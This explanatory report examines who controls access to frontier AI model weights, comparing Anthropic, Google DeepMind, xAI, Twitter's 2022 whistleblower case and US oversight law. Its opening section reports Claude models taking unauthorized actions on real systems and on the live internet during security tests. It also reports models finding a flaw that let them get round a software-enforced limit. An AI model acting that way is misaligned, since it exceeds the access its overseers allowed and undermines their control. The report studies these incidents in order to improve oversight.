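On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic later explained that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and that it had intentionally turned off some of their safeguards for those tests. An outside organization's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told it had none, but someone had misconfigured it and left the connection open. The software's setting differed from the written limit, as it did when the invented researcher's 14 days became 90.

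The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on August 4. During the institute's own testing, Claude Mythos 5 took actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI had set the limit itself, and the software enforced it until the models found a flaw.

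Several organizations therefore shared responsibility for the limits on Claude. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards, and the outside testers controlled the connections. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before Anthropic noticed, and that it noticed only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

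Anthropic paused the outside tests and added an automatic check to its own tests that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without these safeguards. In its August 31 account, Anthropic presents the changes as its own decisions and does not mention the board or the trust. OpenAI, by contrast, said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation of its incident.

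Both bodies could have read the July 30 disclosure, and management may well have told them earlier. The board has a right to prompt notice of serious breaches of the policy, but that right may not have covered this incident, because another organization's configuration error is not necessarily a breach, even if the consequences are serious.

The August Risk Report should have gone to the directors and trustees under the usual procedure. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate in that report of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has since linked the greater uncertainty it discussed there to the incidents. The report covers the company's activities only up to July 15, so it may not fully describe the incidents.

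The trust could have used the power it gained in April to request an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not, and wrote that if he were a trustee he would at least request one next time. Management has said it plans to work with METR, which evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents. The trust's right to approve reviewers covers only Risk Reports, and Anthropic has not said whether the trustees had a role in choosing METR.

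## Google DeepMind and xAI: labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies, so the directors with final authority over each lab also oversee businesses that have little to do with AI research. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind along with a search engine, YouTube and a cloud service. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026.

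A parent company can replace a lab's managers without negotiating with a separate board, and it often owns the computers the lab runs on. But its directors have little time for any one lab, and a change in who can read one model's weights is a very small event in a company as large as Alphabet. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, according to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter to shareholders from a Canadian investor group.

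### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London lab, in 2014. The lab's founders had negotiated limits on what Google could do with their work. The main account of those limits is *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the purchase. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The account of the signing rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

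If the report is right, the Ethics Board had more formal power than any other body described so far, because it would have controlled the technology itself. But that control would begin only once artificial general intelligence existed, and somebody would have to decide when it did. The summary doesn't mention any Ethics Board authority over DeepMind's earlier models or over which employees could read them.

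DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If this was the board from the earlier agreement, which is unclear, most of its members worked for the company it was meant to restrain.

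### What a separate board could have controlled

If the talks had given DeepMind independent directors but left it reliant on Google for money and computing power, those directors could have chosen DeepMind's chief executive and set the access policy for its staff. They could also have refused to give a model to Google's product teams, and sued if Google used it anyway.

A new legal structure for DeepMind would have left its model weights on Google's machines, under the same access rules. Google's engineers maintain the systems that a lab's own software runs on, and some of them need administrator rights to do it.

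DeepMind could also have asked for technical protection, such as a requirement that one of its employees approve any access to the weights, much as Google requires a second person's approval for emergency access to its most critical services. Google's staff would still have maintained the software that enforced the requirement. DeepMind could have encrypted the files and kept the keys, but running a model requires decrypting it, normally in the machine's memory. Some hardware can shield a running program from the machine's owner, but the directors would have needed their own expert to confirm that Google had set it up properly.

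Google could also have cut the lab's budget. OpenAI's nonprofit board was legally independent in 2023, but the company's dependence on Microsoft still weakened the board badly. A separate DeepMind board would probably have been in a similar position in any serious dispute.

The board's most useful right might have been something modest, such as automatic notice whenever a Google employee outside the lab gained access to the weights. Notice would not have prevented the access, but it would have given the directors evidence to take to Google's management or to a court.

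### Who decides at Google DeepMind now

Google DeepMind is now a unit of Google, and its head is a manager. Co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

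Alphabet's directors may well have discussed the change beforehand, since a board committee reviews succession plans for senior management. But Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, did not list Hassabis as an executive officer. The person most directly responsible for Google's leading models was thus at least one step below the managers the board formally treats as top executives.

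Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the lab's policy on severe risks, has a short section on governance. The section describes legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but names no council, committee or board. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomed the stronger security standard but called the governance section "thin" and said the framework still relied on the company's own judgment.

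The framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, this requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company. At least for releases, the function is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies as the body that approves them.

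The framework is less specific about who judges security. It recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organization RAND. For most of its thresholds, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is meant to address insiders and well-funded criminals. Measures at this level may include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks on people with sensitive access. The next level, for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, may add controls to prevent anyone from gaining access alone.

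Under its framework, Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because similar models have no better protection. The passage that permits this says only that "we" make the assessment, without assigning it to the governance function that accepts the risks of a release. An engineering lead and a security chief could therefore decide who needs a second approval to read the weights, and the framework would not clearly require them to ask anyone else.

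The framework treats misuse by insiders separately from theft. In it, the lab considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against employees who might use a model to help build a weapon or attack a computer network. That judgment depends on the restrictions staying in place. The lab reviews the framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any updated version. These bodies could include Alphabet's board, but the yearly review would not normally cover edits to a list of approvers.

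Two councils also give advice. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, another of the lab's co-founders. The newer AGI Futures Council, according to Google, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, and makes recommendations on long-term questions, including "technical safety and security priorities". This is the closest connection Google has described between Alphabet's directors and the security of its most advanced models. Google does not say which directors take part, and Pichai is both a director and a manager. Because the council only makes recommendations, its members can raise concerns about access but cannot block a change.

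### What Alphabet's directors would hear

Alphabet's directors have a better way to get information about security than about AI. According to the *Cybersecurity* disclosure in Alphabet's annual report for 2025, the board's Risk and Compliance Committee oversees cybersecurity risks and incidents, and senior managers regularly discuss them with the committee's members. An internal audit team independently tests the company's cybersecurity controls.

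The charter of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee lets its members investigate any matter they consider necessary, "with full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees", and hire outside advisers at the company's expense. The members are three independent directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. They could, for example, demand a list of everyone who can approve access to the weights of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and pay an expert to compare it with the written policy.

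But they would need a reason to look. The charter does not mention AI, cybersecurity or access to systems. Managers escalate security incidents according to how much they might matter to Alphabet as a whole, which senior management ultimately decides. An authorized increase in the number of approvers is not an incident, so this process would not bring it to the committee. The internal audit team might find it, and the same three directors would hear of any significant problem because they also form the Audit Committee.

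Alphabet's own documents are also slightly unclear about who on the board is responsible for cybersecurity. The annual report assigns it to the Risk and Compliance Committee, while the proxy statement lists it as a subject for the full board. Under the charter, the committee is not responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly. The two probably share the work, with the committee examining the details and reporting to the rest of the board. But if no one told the directors about a serious change in access, the committee and the full board could each say the other should have asked about it.

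SHARE raised a similar objection about AI in general. It wanted Alphabet to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter, noting that Microsoft and Meta had each assigned some AI oversight to a board committee. It added that Google had removed a commitment on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in 2025, and that shareholders could not tell whether the board had known. Alphabet replied that the whole board regularly and extensively discusses AI strategy, and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change.

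Alphabet reasonably argues that AI affects nearly everything it does, so a single committee could not handle all of it. The argument is weaker for a narrow subject such as access to model weights, because one committee could easily receive a short quarterly report on it. But SHARE's proposal focused on human rights and would not have required such a report.

The proposal won less than 4% of the vote in June 2026. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the votes, so it could not have passed without at least one of them, but most other shareholders cannot have supported it either. Shareholders had achieved more with a lawsuit accusing Alphabet's directors of tolerating anticompetitive behaviour. The settlement led to the creation of the Risk and Compliance Committee, and Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to reorganize how its board oversees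 compliance.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The best-documented failures of internal approval at xAI concern Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message. Editing the prompt changes how Grok behaves for all users at once, without retraining.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. He said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking for confirmation. xAI reversed the change.

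At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in dozens of replies on X, Musk's social network, even when the original posts were on unrelated subjects, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025). xAI called both this change and the one in February unauthorized (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

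xAI published an explanation the next day. It said the May change had violated its policies and that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and said it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the statement.

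This time xAI did not identify the person responsible or explain how they had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* added that xAI had not said what happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a junior engineer found a gap in the software or someone senior had the power to skip the review. Fixing the software would stop the engineer but not a senior person who could undo the fix.

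### Why prompts matter for access to weights

Editing Grok's prompt required permission to change a running product, but not to read or copy the model's weights, so neither incident shows that xAI guarded its weights badly. Many companies protect their most valuable files more strictly than the settings of a public service.

In both cases, the question is whether one person can take a sensitive action alone when the written policy requires two. In May, xAI's policy called for someone to review changes to the prompt, but its software let a change reach users without that review. The new checks were supposed to enforce the policy through access permissions. They would work only if no one could switch them off alone, and xAI did not say in its statement who would administer them.

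A failure of this kind would be harder to detect and reverse if it involved model weights. Users quickly noticed the altered prompt because Grok's public answers were plainly wrong, and xAI could restore the earlier text. If an employee gained improper access to the weights, Grok's replies on X would not change, so users would have no sign of it. If the employee copied the files, removing the permission afterwards would not recover the copies.

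Requiring a second approver can stop an employee from acting alone, but it does little when the company's leaders want the change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI itself instructed Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users complained of a shift to the right. Publishing the prompts was a more useful safeguard in this case because outsiders could read the new instructions and argue about them, but a lab could not be as open about who can access its weights.

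### Musk's control of SpaceX

Since February 2026, SpaceX's board has had final authority over xAI. Its members also oversee rocket launches and a satellite internet service, so, like Alphabet's directors, they can give the AI lab only part of their attention. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that supervises him.

Page and Brin have comparable power over Alphabet's board, but only when they vote together, and neither is its chief executive. At SpaceX, a director who objected to Musk's own access to a model would be opposing the person whose votes keep that director in office. The board could still reserve decisions about access for itself or ask for regular reports, but such a rule would last only as long as Musk accepted it, unless a law or a contract with someone outside the company also required it.

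xAI has a safety framework too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's Risk Management Framework from 2025 among 12 such policies. xAI adopted it as a separate company, before SpaceX's directors had any authority over the lab. For those directors to have a dependable role in access decisions, SpaceX would have to give them one in a later version or in the board's own rules.

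### The case for concentrated control

Supporters of concentrated control can point to OpenAI in 2023, when directors, executives, employees and an investor pursued conflicting aims for five days. A controlling owner who is also chief executive can order an administrator to close a gap immediately and dismiss anyone who refuses. Responsibility is also clear. If access at xAI is too wide, Musk has the power to narrow it and cannot blame a board for blocking him.

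xAI's record supports the claim about speed. The company reversed the February change soon after users complained, and Grok appeared to be working normally the day after the May incident. Committees at Alphabet or trustees at Anthropic could hardly have acted faster.

But xAI began each correction only after the public had seen the damage, and the first correction did not prevent a second incident. In February, the company restored the prompt and blamed an employee. Three months later, someone could still change the prompt without a review. Directors didn't need to understand Grok's code to ask in March whether the software now enforced a second approval, and asking might have prompted xAI to fix the problem in time.

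The claim about responsibility is even weaker. When one person is in charge, it's obvious whom to blame, but that person doesn't have to explain anything. xAI never identified who made the May change, and because Musk controls the company, outside shareholders cannot vote him out for keeping quiet.

Concentrated control works worst when the owner himself wants wider access. Employees who refused him could expect little help from the board, because its directors depend on his votes. Alphabet's arrangement is somewhat safer, because its internal auditors test security controls and three independent directors can demand the records. Those directors also depend on the founders' votes to keep their seats, but Pichai, who runs the company, could not remove them himself for asking who has access to Gemini.

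## Twitter in 2022: what the board was told about staff access

AI labs have published little about how many people can access their most sensitive systems, and even less about what their directors are told about this. In 2022, a former security chief of Twitter (now X) described both on the record for that company.

Peiter Zatko, a hacker widely known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Four months earlier, a 17-year-old and his friends had obtained passwords by phoning employees and pretending to be technical support. They then used Twitter's internal tools to post from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. Parag Agrawal, then chief technology officer, became chief executive in November 2021 and dismissed Zatko seven weeks later.

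Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022) sets out Zatko's allegations. His lawyers sent it to three US government agencies in July 2022, and he repeated the main allegations to senators under oath that September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, *Data Security at Risk* (2022), links to the disclosure and most of its exhibits.

### Half the staff

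Twitter's "production environment" was the live service and its users' data. According to the disclosure, 46% of employees (2,763 of 5,917) had privileged access to it in December 2020, and 51% (3,995 of 7,714) had it a year later. The share rose by five percentage points, but the number of employees with access rose by about 45% because Twitter was also hiring.

The disclosure gives inconsistent figures for the size of the company. One passage applies the 51% to about 11,000 full-time employees, which would mean about 5,600 people had access. Other passages give a staff of 8,000 or 10,000. The share with access is about half in every version, so it is more reliable than any of the headcounts.

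At the hearing, Zatko explained why such a high share of staff had access (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). He said Twitter had no separate environment for testing software, so engineers worked on the live service and each received some access by default. About half the company were engineers. If he was right, hiring was enough to give 1,200 more people access without anyone loosening an access rule. Directors who had asked to hear about every rule change would not have been told about the increase.

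Zatko's statements about logging became milder over time. On January 6, 2021, during the attack on the US Capitol, he asked how to seal off the production environment in case an employee tried to damage it. He learned that nobody could, and the disclosure adds that "there was no logging of who went into the environment". At the hearing, he said a senior engineer had told him that Twitter lacked centralized logging. Zatko (2022) later wrote in *Questions for the Record* of "insufficient logging", or insufficient monitoring of the logs, with some exceptions.

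The milder version is more credible. According to the disclosure itself, the engineers' login system registered 1,500 to 3,000 failed attempts a day, so Twitter was keeping some logs. But it had great difficulty tracing what an insider had done. Zatko testified that monitoring one suspected foreign agent took a special team and a purpose-built environment. His percentages therefore count the people who could enter the production environment, and Twitter generally could not tell what they did there.

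### From access records to a committee slide

The figures on staff access changed as they were reported up the company. Engineers' records showed who could enter production systems, and Zatko summarized them as the share of all employees who had that access. By December 2021, the material Agrawal approved for the board's Risk Committee covered only one part of the problem, a part that was improving, and the committee received a graph with a falling line.

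Directors had first heard the 46% figure that February. Zatko had prepared a detailed written report, but a company lawyer told him not to send it and to brief the board orally, at a high level. Zatko later interpreted this as part of an effort to deceive the directors. The lawyer may instead have wanted to keep damaging findings out of documents that opponents could obtain in a lawsuit, as companies often do. Either way, the directors probably had no detailed report to compare with what they saw in December.

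Twitter's directors did respond to accurate figures when they got them. Around May 2021, Zatko arranged for the Risk Committee to be told how far Twitter had got with a standard process for developing and testing software. Twitter had only a template, which it had introduced on roughly 8% to 12% of projects. One director was incensed, because the board had heard for years that the work was getting closer to completion. An executive later phoned Zatko to say that he and Agrawal were upset and deserved credit for their efforts.

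The December graph covered a project called the "system access plan", which applied to a small percentage of users and to only one of several ways of connecting to Twitter's servers. The falling line may have been accurate for that project and drawn honestly. If so, it became misleading only when executives presented it to directors as evidence about access in general.

The same material attributed 7% of security incidents to access control, while Zatko put the share at 60%. It also reported that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but left out that the software was flagging about a third of those computers as critically insecure.

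Zatko kept the material out of the full board's meeting on December 9. On December 14, Agrawal said it would go to the Risk Committee unchanged, and the committee received it before its December 16 meeting. During that meeting, one employee messaged another that the access figures were "wildly different from the overall". The second employee asked whether the first was going to clarify, and did not want to have to explain it all again the next quarter.

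These messages are the best evidence in the disclosure because the employees wrote them at the time, a month before Zatko's dismissal. They show that people following the meeting thought the committee was getting a false picture, but not that anyone intended it. The published disclosure redacts long passages about that week, including any account of who chose the subset.

In January 2022 Zatko began documenting what he considered fraud, and Twitter's chief compliance officer opened an investigation. Agrawal dismissed Zatko on January 19. The compliance officer kept emailing Zatko for his corrections, and around February 14 Zatko sent a 27-page report to the company and two directors. His lawyers believe the Risk Committee held an emergency meeting about it two days later. If so, the committee got his correction two months after the graph.

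The directors knew, however, that too many people had access. Late in 2021, two privacy managers told the board that every new employee could reach data their role did not require. When Senator Mike Lee asked what the directors had done about it, Zatko replied that they had heard this before and had ordered no change, although according to his own disclosure they had approved his three-year plan for security and privacy. His claim that executives misled the board is therefore strongest about the graph, which suggested that the number of people with access was falling.

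### Twitter's reply and what others have tested

Twitter told CNN (2022) that members of its engineering and product teams could enter the production environment if they had a specific business justification. Half the staff could have had access under this rule. Twitter's account seems to conflict with Zatko's statement that every engineer received access on joining, but the written policy may have required a justification that the software never checked.

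Twitter complained of Zatko's "opportunistic timing" in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Musk was then trying to back out of buying the company, and the disclosure supported his complaints about fake accounts. Zatko's lawyers wrote that he had begun preparing the disclosure in early March 2022, before Musk expressed any interest in buying Twitter. Agrawal said that he had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that Zatko's account was false.

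After the hearing, Fortune (2022) observed that Zatko had offered no direct proof that executives deliberately deceived regulators, and that many of his arguments rested on opinion or secondhand knowledge. That criticism is reasonable for his claims about earlier years, but it applies less to the 2021 board meetings because he attended all of them.

| Zatko's claim | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
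| About half of employees could reach live systems | Twitter said its engineering and product teams could get access | Wide access confirmed, exact share untested |
| Every engineer received access on joining | Twitter said staff needed a specific business justification | Disputed |
| Twitter usually could not tell who had opened what | Colleagues' remarks, as he recalled them | Untested at the hearing |
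| Insiders could pass user data to foreign governments | A jury convicted a former manager of doing so for Saudi Arabia | Confirmed in one case |
| The December graph misrepresented access | Employees' messages during the meeting | Disputed, but well supported |
| Agrawal knew the committee's material was misleading | Zatko says he warned him beforehand | Disputed |

Agrawal might have answered these claims at the Senate hearing, but he declined to appear, saying it could jeopardize Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the case reached trial. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said the FTC would first need to establish whether Twitter had committed a new violation, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*. The FTC confirmed in March 2023 that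 it was investigating Twitter, but this did not establish that Zatko was right.

### Why the 2011 order did not settle the facts

The FTC had raised the same problem a decade earlier. It alleged that between 2006 and 2009 too many employees had administrative control of Twitter's systems, and that hackers had twice gained that control in 2009. The settlement, which the FTC finalized in 2011, required Twitter to maintain a comprehensive security program and have an independent auditor assess it every other year for ten years. It also barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about security.

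Outside assessors should therefore have examined Twitter's security several times by the time Zatko arrived. But the specialists who reported to him said the company had never complied with the order.

Zatko said the FTC let companies "grade their own homework". He told senators that the assessments relied heavily on interviews, some of the answers came from auditors Twitter had hired, and the FTC did not demand the underlying data. He had also learned that when the FTC asked about a technical weakness, Twitter would describe one narrow fix as though it were typical. The December graph had the same flaw. Much of this happened before he joined, so he relied partly on colleagues' accounts.

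Even a rigorous assessment might not have given directors the figure they needed, which was the number of people with access. The order required a program "reasonably designed" to protect users' information, and an assessor could approve the design while that number kept growing. The assessments were also two years apart, and by Zatko's figures, more than 1,200 additional people gained access within one year. Directors who heard that Twitter had passed an assessment may have seen less reason to ask for a count.

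In May 2022, two months before Zatko's disclosure, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over an alleged violation of the order, without admitting or denying it. That case did not resolve the question of staff access. The complaint, reproduced by the compliance software company Clym, concerned Twitter's use in advertising of contact details that users gave it for security purposes between 2013 and 2019.

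The settlement changed what directors must receive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) requires Twitter to give its board the written security and privacy program, and any evaluations of it, at least once every calendar quarter. An instruction to brief the board only orally would now be hard to reconcile with the order. But managers still write the program, and the clause on reporting to the board does not specifically require a count of people with access. If the company has no board or equivalent body, the documents go to the senior officer responsible for the program, who is presumably already familiar with them.

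Zatko wanted the FTC to use independent auditors and to require data that represented the whole company and that outsiders could verify. He thought one-time fines had little effect because executives and investors treated them as exceptions. In his experience, Twitter responded more to threats to its continuing revenue, such as a ban on making money from a type of data it had repeatedly mishandled.

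### What carries over to an AI lab

An AI lab could produce a graph like Twitter's December one just as easily. When a lab reports that it has cut standing access, as Anthropic did in August 2026, a director could ask how many people and accounts still have it, out of how many in total, and whether the count includes every route to the weights. An internal audit team could check the answer against the permission records.

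The count should be easier to produce for weights than for Twitter's data. Twitter had registered and managed only about 20% of its data sets, so it often did not know what it was protecting or where that data was. A lab's most valuable weights are a small number of very large files, so the lab knows what to look for, though the files may sit on many machines, some belonging to a cloud provider.

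Twitter's 51% was largely a sign of neglected engineering, because a proper test environment could have removed much of the engineers' need for live data. A high percentage at an AI lab would mean something different, because AI researchers often need the weights themselves, and a small lab might have good reasons to give a large share of its staff access.

A low percentage would also be less reassuring at an AI lab, because one person who copies a model's weights takes the whole model. At a lab with 5,000 employees, 1% is still 50 people who could copy the weights. An insider at Twitter could put people in danger by looking up a dissident's location or posting from a politician's account, but a single lookup exposed only some of the company's data. Zatko's percentages also covered only employees, so the same measure at a lab would leave out AI agents.

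His measure would also not show the administrator's edit to the approver list in the invented access request, because the number of people who can read the weights would not change that day. To notice the edit, directors would also need to know how many people can grant access to others.

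## What the law requires boards to know about access

Twitter's directors probably broke no law by relying on a misleading graph about staff access. Twitter was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial arm and Alphabet are Delaware corporations too. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs the directors with final authority over xAI.

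Other rules require companies to control access to sensitive systems or to give directors some information about security. They mostly let the company decide whether directors learn who can read a model's weights.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

A Delaware court described directors' duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company, and lawyers call lawsuits over a breach of that duty "Caremark claims". Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2022) explain in *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* that directors can be personally liable if they "utterly failed" to set up a way for the board to learn about critical risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored what it showed, such as clear warnings of illegal conduct ("red flags").

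To hold directors liable, shareholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Negligence is not enough, and many companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness.

Judges used to dismiss almost every Caremark claim at the first stage. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak. The board had no system for monitoring food safety compliance, which the court considered "mission critical". Shareholders have since tried to extend this reasoning to computer security.

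The main test was a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of SolarWinds, which sold software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the software, and the company said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. Its share price fell by almost 40% after it disclosed the attack in December 2020. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022) sets out the shareholders' allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

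Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, executives briefed one of them once, in February 2019. That committee planned to return to the subject the following January but never scheduled the meeting. Neither committee reported to the full board, which did not discuss cybersecurity. The company also used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, and an outsider pointed this out to its technology staff.

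The judge, Sam Glasscock, agreed that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers, but he dismissed the suit. The shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law. The company had a reporting system, though a poor one, and the shareholders did not allege that anyone had told the directors about the password. "Carelessness absent scienter is not bad faith," he wrote. Scienter means knowing that one is acting wrongly. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

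On these facts, one committee briefing in two years was enough to protect the directors. The reasoning also gives boards an incentive to stay uninformed. Directors run at least some legal risk if they learn that an administrator has expanded a list of approvers and do nothing, but they cannot have ignored the change in bad faith if they never heard about it.

The same court reduced that risk in August 2026, when it dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers. A panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in 2024 because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. For years the directors had received reports about manufacturing problems, some involving breaches of safety rules. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) says the judge thought these reports might show that the reporting system was working.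 Directors who try to run a reasonable reporting system have met their basic duty, and courts will usually defer to their decisions about how to respond to the reports.

The Boeing ruling gives an AI lab's directors one less excuse for not asking about access in detail, because the judge did not want thorough reporting to become evidence of disloyalty. But under the same ruling, directors would probably not be liable if they read every quarter that too many people can access the weights and left the problem to management.

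Courts let some claims against directors proceed. Yim and colleagues contrast Boeing with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which the court allowed a claim because the directors had allegedly spent a year and a half considering how to end illegal practices they knew about. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another claim that survived, alleging a failure to act on clear warnings of sexual misconduct.

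Trials are very rare. One against Meta's directors opened in July 2025, perhaps the first involving a public company, according to a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the parties settled almost at once. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, more than a decade after the litigation began. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, although their testimony had raised doubts about how warnings reached them.

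### What officers must pass on

Directors get most of their information from executives, so the executives' duty may matter more than the directors'. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) established that officers owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility. They must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems that can supply the board, and they must deal with the warning signs they see or report them upward. An officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside their area.

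Suppose a lab's security chief is senior enough to count as an officer and discovers that one administrator can rewrite the list of people who approve access to the weights. The security chief should fix the problem or report it to a superior. That superior is usually the chief executive, so reporting it helps little if the chief executive ordered the change in permissions.

Officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith. Shareholders face a further obstacle because the board normally decides whether the company should sue an officer. In the McDonald's case, shareholders sued a former head of human resources accused of ignoring and committing sexual harassment. The claim survived its first challenge, but the same judge dismissed it soon afterwards because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

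### When weak security is also illegal

The SolarWinds suit failed partly because poor security rarely breaks a law in the United States. Arlen (2025), in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity*, argues that the shareholders chose the wrong claim. Misleading customers about security is illegal even where the weak security is not, and SolarWinds allegedly misled its customers. If customers would leave if they learned the truth, she argues, the risk that those statements are false is a mission-critical legal risk. The board must then make one of its committees responsible for that risk and require management to report any serious gap between what the company tells customers and what its systems do.

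AI labs make many such statements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that access to model weights requires a second person's approval. If a lab quietly stopped enforcing that rule while business customers relied on it, Arlen's theory would give its directors a legal reason to have asked whether the rule was still being enforced. But the theory is untested in this setting. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied Caremark to a failure of AI governance.

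Arlen also points to exceptions, where the law does prescribe security measures. One of them is New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies.

### New York's rule for financial companies

The rule, 23 NYCRR 500, applies to banks, insurers and other businesses licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). An AI lab would not normally need such a licence, but the rule is a useful comparison because it regulates access permissions in detail and specifies what a company's governing body must receive.

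| Task | Who must do it | How often | Must the board take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the cybersecurity policy | A senior officer or the governing body | At least yearly | No |
| Report on the cybersecurity program | The security chief, in writing | At least yearly, and promptly on material issues | Yes, it receives the report |
| Review all users' access privileges | The company's staff | At least yearly | No |
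| Certify compliance or admit noncompliance | The highest-ranking executive and the security chief | Yearly, by April 15 | No |

The policy must cover access controls and identity management. NYDFS's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* requires approval by "a senior officer or the covered entity's senior governing body", so a senior officer can approve a bank's access policy without a vote by its directors.

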